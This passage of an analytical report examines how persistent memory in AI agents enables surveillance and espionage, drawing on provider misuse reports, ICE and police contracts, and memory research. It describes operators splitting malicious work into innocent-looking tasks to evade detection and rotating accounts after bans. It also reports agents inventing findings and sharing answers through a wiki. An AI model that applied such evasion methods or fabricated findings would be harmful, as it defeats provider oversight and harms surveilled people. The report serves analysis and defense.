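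Providers also select the cases they publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. The published cases show that such operations exist, but not how common they are or which governments run the most. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot check most of the findings because the conversations are private.

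Anthropic is highly confident in its attribution of the Iranian units, but has low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor rather than a state agency. For that case, it cites the operator's use of Chinese and targets that match the priorities of Chinese state security.

In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. The published cases fit this, since Uyghurs, Tibetans and exiled Iranians were targets long before language models existed. But they are weaker evidence for it if investigators recognise a state operation partly by its familiar targets, because investigators are then more likely to miss one with new targets.

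### Immigration enforcement and police in the United States

Evidence about American agencies comes mainly from contracts, official inventories and journalism. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) listed 51 uses of AI in 2025, nearly double its 2024 total. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) listed 83. These counts cover many kinds of AI, so they don't show how often either agency uses AI agents.

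ICE has bought at least one product that its maker describes as AI agents. According to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*, the agency paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87, which says its agents quickly find people and map their families and associates. Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* concludes that ICE was probably buying a tool to help investigators work faster, not a system that operates without human oversight.

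The results appear to go into ICE's case-management software, which Palantir built, so the lasting record again seems to be in the agency's own system. ICE hasn't disclosed how the agents work or what data they use. Biometric Update warns that network mapping can also bring relatives, roommates and casual acquaintances into an enforcement dossier even if they have done nothing wrong.

Palantir also supplies a tool, ELITE. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, says that the tool uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants so that officers can build leads. 404 Media's *ELITE the Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid* reports that the tool also receives addresses from the federal health department. ICE uses it to find areas where many people it might detain may be.

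Contextual integrity helps explain what is at stake when ELITE takes addresses that people gave a health agency for one purpose and uses them for a very different one. The department at first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", a category for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, but then determined that it was not.

Contractors still do much of the work of finding people for ICE. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the nonprofit American Immigration Council, reports that ICE sends each company up to 50,000 names a month. The companies search databases, increasingly with AI, and photograph homes and workplaces. They earn bonuses for verifying a location within one or two weeks, and the council fears this will make their work less accurate. The public doesn't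 know which databases the companies use or how they correct mistakes.

In August 2026 ICE placed another $57.1 million in orders with 14 such companies, according to a report listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That is far more than AI Solutions 87 is known to have been paid, and the 14 companies may use similar software. Alongside its spending on AI, ICE plans to bring in 142 intelligence analysts under a programme called ERO ONE, whereas the Chinese religious affairs desk reportedly replaced analysts with AI. In *$100 Million ICE “Intelligence” Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) criticises ERO ONE as a vague search for threats in large collections of data.

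YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that an ICE agent in Maine used a Palantir-built case database to log photographs and licence plates of people observing an immigration operation. The Department of Homeland Security has denied keeping a database of protesters.

Police departments are adopting AI mainly to search evidence they already have. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that Oklahoma City's police force is one of 35 US agencies in the early stages of adopting a product called Longeye. One employee used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' jail calls and now spends less than five. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, have adopted a competing product, Closure, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026).

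Another company, TRULEO, sells AI agents to police departments that run on the departments' own computers. It says in a press release that it has developed dozens of skills for the agents, including some for analysing licence plate readings, and that hundreds of agencies use its platform. A department that has the platform may not use every skill.

In Oklahoma City, an investigator used Longeye to translate ten of a suspect's phone calls and found a confession to child rape, which made a plea agreement likely in a case that had been heading for trial. But a search of jail calls also covers what relatives and friends say, including people the police do not suspect of any crime.

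## How saved records let agents carry out a harmful operation over many sessions

The databases and dossiers in the surveillance cases hold information about people. In an operation that lasts for weeks, the agent also needs saved records of the operation itself. Without them, a person has to brief the agent at the start of every session, which limits the operation to that person's pace.

### What has to survive between sessions

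A harmless project illustrates what such records contain. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Every session started with an empty context window, so five things had to be in files:

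- the goal, which each session received in the same written instructions
- the work already done, which was in the shared code and in progress notes
- the findings, including approaches that had failed
- the next steps, in a list of remaining tasks
- the division of labour, meaning which agent was working on which task

One kind of saved record, the state file, carries the status of a task from one session to the next. An engineer at Anthropic describes using one when an agent's context window was filling up. The software cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a file containing the state of the work and the next steps. These resets were essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. Those runs lasted hours, however, and an operation that resumes a week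 later still needs a state file.

A shared store is a file or database that several agents read and write. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a task. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) explains that agents first load a short description of each skill and open the full instructions only when a task requires them. An agent can therefore have many skills available without filling its context window.

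| What must survive | State file | Shared store | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | States it for the next session | States it for every agent | Implies it at most |
| Work done | Lists finished steps | Lists every agent's finished tasks | – |
| Findings | Keeps results and dead ends | Combines results from all agents | Turns past lessons into instructions |
| Next steps | Names them | Holds a queue of open tasks | Gives the usual order of steps |
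| Division of labour | Only if someone adds it | Shows who has claimed what | – |

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that ran much of its routine work through skills. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the skills.

### The cost of starting over

Suppose an agent has to convert 20 spreadsheets to a new format, one after another, and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent saves its progress, it only has to retry the current spreadsheet after a failure. Each spreadsheet takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the whole task takes 20/0.9, or about 22 attempts.

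Now suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the first spreadsheet. It then needs 20 successes in a row, and the chance of managing that on any one run is only 12%. Let Eₙ be the average number of attempts needed for n successes in a row. The agent must first achieve n − 1 in a row and then make one more attempt, which fails 10% of the time and forces it to begin again:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + 0.1 × Eₙ

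This simplifies to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) / 0.9. Starting from E₀ = 0 and applying the rule 20 times gives (0.9⁻²⁰ − 1) / 0.1, or about 72 attempts. The same two formulas work for other tasks:

| Stages | Success rate per attempt | Attempts if progress is saved | Attempts if every failure means starting over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 22 | 72 |
| 50 | 90% | 56 | 1,930 |
| 20 | 99% | 20 | 22 |
| 200 | 99% | 202 | 646 |

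Saved progress helps greatly when a task is long enough that the agent is likely to make an error before finishing, but hardly matters for a short task that the agent performs reliably. A more reliable model therefore needs records less for the same task, but may still need them for a longer one.

The calculation assumes that all stages are equally difficult, that attempts are independent, and that the agent can retry without limit. If the model can't do stage 12, saved progress won't help. The calculation also assumes that saving takes no extra work, that the records are correct, and that the agent notices each failure immediately. The restart case is also an extreme, because within one session an agent can still see what it has finished, and even a fresh agent could look in the folder and find 11 converted spreadsheets. The real benefit of a record usually lies between the two columns.

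Saving progress is now a standard feature of commercial services. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that kept an agent and the log of its work in the same container, a sealed-off software environment, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container so that a replacement can read it and continue from the last recorded event.

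### GTG-1002: resuming and handing over

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail a harmful operation that used saved records. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work (the individual steps), while people chose the targets and approved the most important decisions.

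Claude kept a separate context of the work for each target across sessions spanning several days, so the operators could continue after an interruption without reconstructing what had happened.

The operators' own software tracked the state of the whole campaign and gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The malicious purpose was visible only in the combined record, which makes such operations harder for a provider to detect.

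Written findings also saved the operators time. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next phase. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and needed 5 to 20 minutes of human attention.

Throughout the campaign, Claude also wrote files recording what it had found, what data it had taken and how far each attack had progressed. Operators could pass these files to one another. Anthropic says there is evidence that the group later passed its access to additional teams, who could have used the files to learn what had already been done.

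Almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. A catalogue entry by the US nonprofit MITRE mentions the same record-keeping, but it relies on Anthropic's account. Anthropic doesn't say how many times the operators resumed interrupted work.

Other groups have since used the method. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations. They kept target lists, stolen passwords, the state of each attack and standing instructions from one session to the next. After each round of reconnaissance, the system saved its findings and used them to add targets for the next round, much as IcebergExplorer uses known facts to write new searches. Thirteen agents also collected public material on a schedule, including US military and government web pages, and some of the group's work continued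 while its members were away.

### GTG-84002: one mission in hundreds of sessions

A saved file can also sustain an operation by giving separate sessions the same goal, even if no session continues the work of another. In the GTG-84002 operation, a single operator ran a Claude-based persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, a master doctrine file built into the platform's setup gave Claude the same mission, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". Anthropic links the operation with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates.

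As part of the mission, the operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also compiled files on members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN investigators. The doctrine file let separate sessions about testimony and social media serve the same aim without the operator explaining it again.

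The file is a borderline case of persistent memory. Anthropic's account doesn't say that Claude could change it, so it may have worked more like a permanent instruction than like notes. It also supplied only the goal, so the operator still had to keep track of which accounts existed and which reports were finished, whether in the platform or elsewhere.

A stable mission does not guarantee results either. The activity reached several social media platforms, but Anthropic could not confirm that any of the testimony or dossiers reached their intended audiences.

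A goal stored outside the provider's service can survive a ban, as the security services' databases can. In Bangladesh, one operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The operator's own program requested the content in fixed batches, so the operator could presumably switch to a new account with little preparation.

People can use saved files to coordinate with each other as well as across sessions, and those who share a file may never need to make contact. In the operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, one participant loaded the group's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, although the participants showed no visible signs of coordination.

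### Several agents with one store

Computer scientists have used shared stores called "blackboards" to coordinate programs since at least 1980. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a blackboard as a data structure that every agent can read and change. In its example, each entry has an author, a time and a confidence score.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) presents a newer system in which agents choose tasks from a queue. An agent claims a task, checks what the others are doing, does the work and adds its findings to a shared store. Other agents can build on those findings or correct them. No central agent has to pass messages around, and the agents don't need to run at the same time. Connecting every pair of 16 agents directly would take 120 connections, but with a shared store each agent needs only one.

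Carlini's agents claimed tasks by saving a file named after the task. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software made the second choose another. This worked well while there were many separate problems. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one until Carlini found a way to give each a different part of the problem.

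A shared memory store is most useful when the work divides into independent pieces. Profiling divides this way because an agent can write one person's dossier without waiting for anyone else's. A break-in may be harder to divide because each step depends on the one before, although agents can still attack several targets in parallel.

Agents may also share information without their developers intending it. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that researchers found that agents they believed to be OpenAI's had used a public wiki to share answers to their tasks. OpenAI said it had not had a chance to review the study before publication.

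### Mistakes that stay in the record

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If an invented finding is saved, a later session or another team may build on it.

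Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed such mistakes through simulated 15-turn conversations. They planted one false statement in the assistant's third reply and counted only the cases in which it had entered the assistant's memory. The error soon became rare in ordinary answers, but it lasted longer in memory, and the assistant could still repeat it when asked directly. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%.

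Whether the error persisted also depended on how the system stored its memory. The error gradually disappeared when the system repeatedly rewrote a single summary, but remained when it stored each exchange as a separate entry. A log that only grows would presumably keep such errors too. The repair test used only one small, older model, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents.

Distorted memories do less damage when an agent has an independent source of information. In *MemDoctor*'s experiments (2026), 80% of planted distortions were still in memory at the end of the conversation. They raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the system had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. An agent that can retest a password is less likely to be misled than one that has only a note that it works.

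Mistakes in skills can be harder to remove. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent follows a faulty rule, saves a record of what it did, and later derives a new rule from that record. Deleting the first rule doesn't delete the rules derived from it. This may help explain why removing harmful skills recovered so little performance in the study that Lin and colleagues summarise.

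Wang and colleagues tested a remedy on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. Their agent kept records of past attempts but wrote new guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards. It succeeded 59.9% of the time, averaged over three models and three test sets, compared with 49.0% for agents that saved only their rules and 49.3% for agents that saved both rules and records. A simple agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged about 41%, so saved rules still helped overall, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

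A careful operator could have one agent check another's work. The Anthropic engineer found that agents tend to praise their own output even when it is mediocre, and that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. But the evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment and still missed bugs. In one test, using a planner, builder and evaluator together cost more than 20 times as much as using a single agent.

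### Files as evidence

Notes saved for later sessions can also help investigators. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who broke into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026. The operator left AI-written plans, working notes and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, so Amazon's investigators could see how the operator used AI at each stage and how often the attacks failed. In one assessment, the operator conceded that a victim's most important systems were "well-protected".

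The doctrine file in GTG-84002 was similarly revealing because it named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. An operator who explained the mission aloud to a few human assistants would not have left such a document.

These cases may make the records seem easier to find than they usually are, because investigators are more likely to find those that operators stored carelessly. Operators can encrypt their files or delete them when the work is finished. Encryption doesn't hide the contents from the model, though, because an agent has to read a note to use it. Unless the operator runs an open-weight model privately, the note's text passes through the provider's computers whenever the agent reads it.

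## How much of the added capability comes from memory

Operators who use AI agents to watch people have benefited from several changes at once. Models have improved, agents can search the web and query databases, an agent's work costs far less than an analyst's, and agents can keep records between sessions. If the first three changes account for most of the new capability, restricting memory would protect few people.

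### Four causes

The profiling studies allow a rough comparison for three of the four.

| Cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | GPT-4o without and with web search | 0 and about 5 true facts per person |
| Better model | IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o and with Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 65 and 89 true facts per person |
| Cheap labour | Paleka and colleagues' agent at $16 and at $70 per person | 55% and 78% of questions answered correctly |
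| Memory | None published | – |

The figures for data and models come from the test in which Chen and colleagues profiled 30 researchers. Without web search, GPT-4o made about four claims per person, and annotators judged all of them false. With search, it found about five true facts per person, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised that to between eight and nine. IcebergExplorer found about 65 with the same model, but it also read far more text, so the increase can't all be due to its store.

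More computation doesn't necessarily produce more correct facts, either. Meta AI's research mode processed about 98,000 tokens per person, but fewer than 1% of the facts it reported were correct. It used a different model and different software from GPT-4o, so this result doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done with a large token budget and no memory store.

The four causes also depend on one another. A better model finds little if it has nothing to search, and a memory store is useless until the agent has found something to put in it. Dividing the total into fixed shares, such as 40% for models and 10% for memory, therefore makes little sense. An experiment can, however, measure how much worse an agent does when it loses its memory and keeps everything else.

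### An experiment that would isolate memory

In an ablation, engineers remove one component of a system and rerun the evaluation with the rest unchanged. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an ablation of memory has to keep the model, instructions, tasks, token budget, software and scoring the same. Otherwise a difference in scores could come from any of them.

To measure how much memory adds to profiling, researchers could have two copies of an agent follow the same 50 consenting volunteers for six months, each with $10 to spend per volunteer per month. One copy would save its file on each volunteer and reload it every month. The other would start each month with only the volunteer's name and employer. At the end, the volunteers would check both files, and the researchers would count the true facts, the false ones and the changes each copy had noticed, such as a new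 job. The $10 would have to cover writing and reading notes, because otherwise the copy with memory would have a larger budget.

A third copy could spend all $60 in the last month. If its file were as good as the one built up over six months, an operator could get the same result from one large search, without any memory.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends basing the main comparison on tasks for which the memory store had something relevant to return. If the agent found nothing about a volunteer in the first five months, the researchers would learn little from that volunteer's results about the value of notes.

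Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on profiling. The nearest evidence comes from harmless tasks.

### Tests on harmless tasks

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a memory tool, which lets Claude save files and read them in later sessions, and context editing, which clears old search results from the context window during a session and stores nothing for later. On an internal test of multi-step searching, context editing alone improved performance by 29%, and the two together improved it by 39%. If the original agent had scored 100 points, it would have scored 129 with context editing and 139 with both, so the memory tool added 10 points, or about 8%.

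*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) gives both figures, but the caption at the top of the article attributes the full 39% gain to agent memory.

Even the 8% is uncertain, because Anthropic did not report a result for the memory tool alone, the number of tasks or the original score. It also didn't say whether any task ran over several sessions. If none did, the test measured the value of taking notes during a task, and persistent memory may be worth more or less than that. Anthropic published the results in September 2025 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it has since replaced with stronger models.

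A newer test, *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does use separate sessions. It gave a small OpenAI model chains of tasks in which later sessions depended on earlier ones. The chains most similar to profiling were 221 web searches in which each session added another condition that the answer had to meet. The agent got the final answer right in 6% of cases when the software pasted the whole history into the context window, and in 28% when a simple keyword search picked out relevant passages instead.

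Other tasks showed no such benefit. In shopping and group travel planning, success was at or near zero with every kind of memory. Across the tasks, the five dedicated memory systems averaged 12% to 14% success, slightly below the 16% for the full history. The tests compared ways of carrying information forward, so they don't show how an agent with no information from earlier sessions would have done. The researchers also removed every search that an agent could complete in one go, which makes memory look more necessary than it is for ordinary searches.

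*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Its 451 questions are about the quirks of particular websites that agents had used in earlier sessions, such as an online shop's administration pages. On the questions that had an answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.5% without the records of those sessions and 65.3% with the relevant ones. It scored 86.3% when the researchers cut the records down to the key excerpts and added notes. With the relevant records, the small Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.6%, far above the 14.1% that the best of the leading models scored without them.

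In this test, having the records mattered far more than having a better model. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers had filtered out questions that strong models could answer from general knowledge. They also gave the models the right records, which a real agent would have to find.

The gain of about eight percentage points that Wang and colleagues found from saved rules falls between these extremes.

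### How far the results apply to profiling

How much memory helps probably depends on whether the agent can get the information another way. In *LongMemEval-V2* the records were the only source, so the model could do almost nothing without them. Anthropic's agent could search again for whatever it had lost, and the memory tool added much less.

Compiling a first dossier on a stranger is closer to Anthropic's test. The agent has no records from earlier sessions, though working notes may help it during the search. Most of the facts are on public pages that it can open again, so when it later updates the dossier, the old file mainly saves money.

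Memory is essential when the operator is looking for a change or the source has disappeared, as in the example of Nora Velling and the choir's website. It is also essential for phone calls and movements, which nobody can look up later unless a system such as Lakana 360 recorded them. In that case, memory is hard to separate from access to data, since last year's call records are both.

Memory may therefore add little to compiling a single dossier but a great deal to surveillance that lasts for years. This is an inference from other tasks, which differ from profiling in ways that could matter. The test questions had one right answer, while a search for a person turns up namesakes and jokes and has no clear stopping point. Stronger models might also make better use of notes, or need them less.

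### The argument over what is new

A sceptic can object that police forces and data brokers kept files on people for decades before language models existed. Those files already outlasted the employees who wrote them, and an agent with permission to query an old database can use it as memory.

Agents use fairly ordinary storage. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude requests a change to a file and the developer's own software carries it out. Rijo explains that the notes may be in a folder for each user or in database rows. A purpose-built memory system may not be much better than ordinary files. In the test by Wu and colleagues, a standard coding agent that searched the records as plain files scored 69.3%, and the best system they designed for the task scored 72.5%.

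Anthropic's Jacob Klein thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper but does not change its targets. His view supports part of the sceptic's case.

A file is only useful if someone reads it. A conventional database can list everyone in a postcode, but it can't link a complaint about a late train, a concert programme and a police report with a misspelt surname to the same woman. An analyst can, but analysts are expensive. An agent can read these unstructured records, reconcile them and act on them, for instance by correcting the file or drafting a message to the woman's colleagues. Klein told Axios that individual officials and contractors can increasingly automate work that once required teams of analysts.

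Both sides can be right, because the storage is old but agents that can read it at low cost are new. If a police force filled an archive 20 years ago and never had time to go through it, the archive becomes more dangerous to the people in it once the force buys an agent, even if no records have been added. Lower costs can also widen surveillance without changing its targets in Klein's sense, since a government might watch the same groups as before but reach many more of their members.

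The weak point in the reply is its assumption that an agent can reconcile sources accurately. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through three systems that write research reports. The components that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate reached 62% for summaries that combined all the documents found for a query. These mistakes include bad citations as well as unsupported claims, so not all of them would put a false fact in a dossier. But a profiling agent has to combine sources, and a memory store preserves the agent's mistakes.

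### Notes that are more confident than their source

An agent can introduce an error by writing something down. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on overconfident notes that Lin and colleagues describe in their survey. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a claim in a short chat, such as that it is never right to throw away belongings. The researchers then started a new session and asked three questions to which the claim might be relevant. Only notes that the agent had chosen to save could carry over from the chat. The researchers tested 16 models on two agent frameworks.

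In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference or a background fact. In 25%, the note omitted the claim's source. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they were already more inclined to accept. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points. In a more direct test, the researchers firmly told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save the claim. It saved fewer claims, and its failure rate fell from about 36% to 30%.

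Newer models relied on the claims less often overall, but a saved note made a bigger relative difference to them. Their failure rate was 40.8% with a note and 16.8% without one, a ratio of 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the previous generation. This experiment comes closest of all these to testing current agents with and without a lasting record, and it measures a drawback of memory.

A file on a suspect can go wrong in the same way, although the claims in the experiment were unrelated to surveillance. If an officer tells an agent that someone "may have been at the protest", the agent might write "attended the protest" in its notes, and in the next session it would have no reason to doubt them.

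An agent can also lose track of what people have approved. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind IcebergExplorer, tested proposals that an assistant had made and the user had ignored, such as declining all future sales pitches. An agent with a commonly used memory system carried out 26% of the ignored proposals, and 53% when it was given more of the assistant's proposals to read. A security service's agent might likewise suggest questioning someone and later treat that suggestion as a decision, although no official had made one.

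Summaries of a person's opinions carry a related risk. *mimeo* (2026) presents software that turns an expert's public writings into a skill for agents, and warns that the skill can preserve a position the expert has since abandoned or turn a conditional remark into a rule. The experts did not approve these skills and have no way to correct them.

Bad notes also limit what an operator can achieve. In *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026), an agent's completion rate on shopping and travel-planning tasks fell by 5.2 to 6.7 percentage points when it no longer checked its records before relying on them. In surveillance, a similar mistake could make an operator waste time following the wrong person, and the subject of the file may suffer far more from it than the operator does.

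### From one false claim to a false file

If about 3% of claims are wrong, as in the dossier study, a file of 115 independent claims has a 97% chance (1 − 0.97¹¹⁵) of containing at least one falsehood. On average, it contains between three and four.

Errors are not always independent. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), a study of dossiers on scholars, points out that linking the wrong profile to a scholar affects every publication, grant and summary that follows. In the most extreme case, an error rate of 3% per claim could mean that 3% of files were entirely about the wrong person and the rest had no errors. The errors in the study's dossiers seem to have been closer to independent, since almost all of the volunteers found a mistake. Persistent memory could concentrate errors in fewer files if an agent keeps reloading a mistaken identity.

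The 3% figure also depends on how strict the checkers are. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI products that document medical consultations. The share of notes with a flagged error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending only on the standard of review.

### A watch list drawn from a million people

Errors have a different effect when an operator uses files to pick out suspects. Suppose an agent screens the files of one million people, 100 of whom the operator is looking for. It detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

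| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, even though the agent judges about 99% of people correctly. For half of the flags to be correct, the agent could wrongly flag only about one person in 11,000. The cause is the same as in the deanonymization example, where most people had no matching account.

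Keeping records could shorten or lengthen this list. If the operator runs two screenings whose errors are independent and keeps only the people flagged both times, the list shrinks to 81 targets and about 100 others. But if the second screening relies on notes from the first, it will tend to repeat its mistakes, and many more innocent people will stay on the list.

An operator who screens everyone monthly and never removes a name gets a much longer list. If errors are independent from month to month, 11% of innocent people (1 − 0.99¹²), or about 114,000, will be on it after a year.

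A human agency could hardly investigate 10,089 people in depth, so it would have to narrow the list or abandon it. At $100 per dossier, an operator with agents could investigate them all for about $1 million. The dossiers would clear some people, but the operator would also have detailed files on 9,999 people it was never looking for, and most of those files would probably contain mistakes of their own.

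## Technical limits on what an agent stores, recalls and keeps

Developers can protect people by limiting what an agent's memory takes in, what it returns and how long it keeps information, since an agent can't leak a note it never wrote or combine it with others into a dossier. Much of the evidence on how well such limits work comes from one set of experiments in *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), which tested five memory systems, and an agent without memory, on performance, privacy and user control. The researchers, nearly all at the Mila AI institute in Quebec, built one of the five systems, MilaMem, and tested only that one for security. They also wrote a layer of rules that developers can wrap around any memory system.

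### Whether to store an item

The earliest control is a filter on what enters memory. Microsoft advises developers to block passwords, payment data and government ID numbers. These have recognisable formats, so simple software can catch most of them. Topics such as health are harder to filter because people mention them in many ways.

Goel and colleagues tested topic filters with 96 one-sentence facts in 12 categories. They gave MilaMem 12 policies in turn, each banning one category, for example "Do not retain the user's health information". A language model checked every fact against the policy before MilaMem could store it. Each fact was banned under one policy and permitted under the other 11, giving 96 banned cases and 1,056 permitted ones. Without the filter, MilaMem recalled everything. With it, at most 15 banned facts got through, but MilaMem also lost 164 permitted ones. It lost about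 two permitted facts for each banned fact the filter stopped, and the ratio would be worse for someone who rarely mentions the banned topic.

A filter that In and colleagues studied is meant to save space, not to protect privacy. It stores sessions that belong to a longer project and skips those that are one-off requests. The system kept much more of what users later needed when the researchers told it which sessions were which, but the gains were small when it had to work this out for itself. Storing less can therefore help users, but only if the agent can predict what they will want again.

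A filter that judges each item separately also misses secrets that can be inferred only from several items together, as in Yang and colleagues' example of the counselling programme.

### Consent for sensitive items

Under Microsoft's guidance, which treats passwords differently, an agent may store information about health, race, religion or politics if the user explicitly provides it, but should never infer it. For example, an agent that books a table at a kosher restaurant may record the restaurant but should not infer the user's religion from the booking.

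People may give an agent information without agreeing that it can keep it. Someone who mentions a diagnosis to get help with one letter may not expect to see it again two years later. An agent could ask before saving anything sensitive, but this would interrupt people. If it asks too often, they may approve everything without reading, or grant a blanket permission like the one that led a buyer to Matt Robb's house. Goel and colleagues think a memory system should ask for approval both before storing information and before recalling it, whenever the user has set a rule requiring this. Their suite doesn't yet test whether any system does so.

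Consent also fails when the information is about somebody else. If a user writes that their sister has gone into rehab, the agent can ask the user for permission but has no way to ask the sister.

### Separation by purpose

Even a note the user wanted to keep can turn up in the wrong setting. Most memory systems retrieve notes close in meaning to the current task, but this similarity doesn't show whether the recipient should see them. One remedy is to give each project its own memory, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This separation is predictable, but an agent planning a work dinner then can't use an allergy recorded in a health project, and notes within one project can still turn up in the wrong setting.

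A recall policy is more flexible. It leaves the notes in one store and checks each one against the task before the agent sees it. Goel and colleagues tested this on 729 tasks in which an agent wrote a message using notes that contained both appropriate and inappropriate details. Under their policy, a language model let sensitive information through only if the task clearly required it. The table also includes HippoRAG 2, a published system that did well on their memory tests.

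| Set-up | Messages with a leak | Permitted details included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3% | 26% | 34% | 33% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 72% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| MilaMem | 58% | 63% | 75% | 31% |
| MilaMem with recall policy | 32% | 57% | 70% | 46% |

The policy cut the share of messages with a leak by almost half. However, the messages also contained fewer of the details that the agent was allowed to share, and slightly fewer messages were helpful. The tradeoff seems good, although nearly a third of the messages still leaked something.

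The last column, however, shows that the agent with no memory wrote more messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than any of the five memory systems did without a policy. This measure is strict, since a message fails if it contains one inappropriate detail. The figures come from a single run with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. An older model, GPT-4o mini, graded the messages, and the researchers have not checked its grades against human judgement.

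A recall policy controls only which stored notes reach the agent. Withheld notes stay in storage, where a court or the buyer of a bankrupt company could still get them.

### Access by person and role

A provider with millions of users also has to keep each user's memories separate, or it could expose one user's private data to another. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes posts in which Meta employees raised concerns that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. These concerns don't establish that this happened.

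Microsoft argues that ordinary access-control software should enforce the boundaries between users' notes, because instructions to a language model are not a reliable barrier. Checking whether a note belongs to the person asking is simpler than judging whether a detail suits a task, because ownership is a yes-or-no question. Lin and colleagues describe three ways to stop one user's notes from reaching another: keep separate stores, filter the search by owner, or check the owner of each result before the model reads it. In experiments with synthetic users, each method could block the leak.

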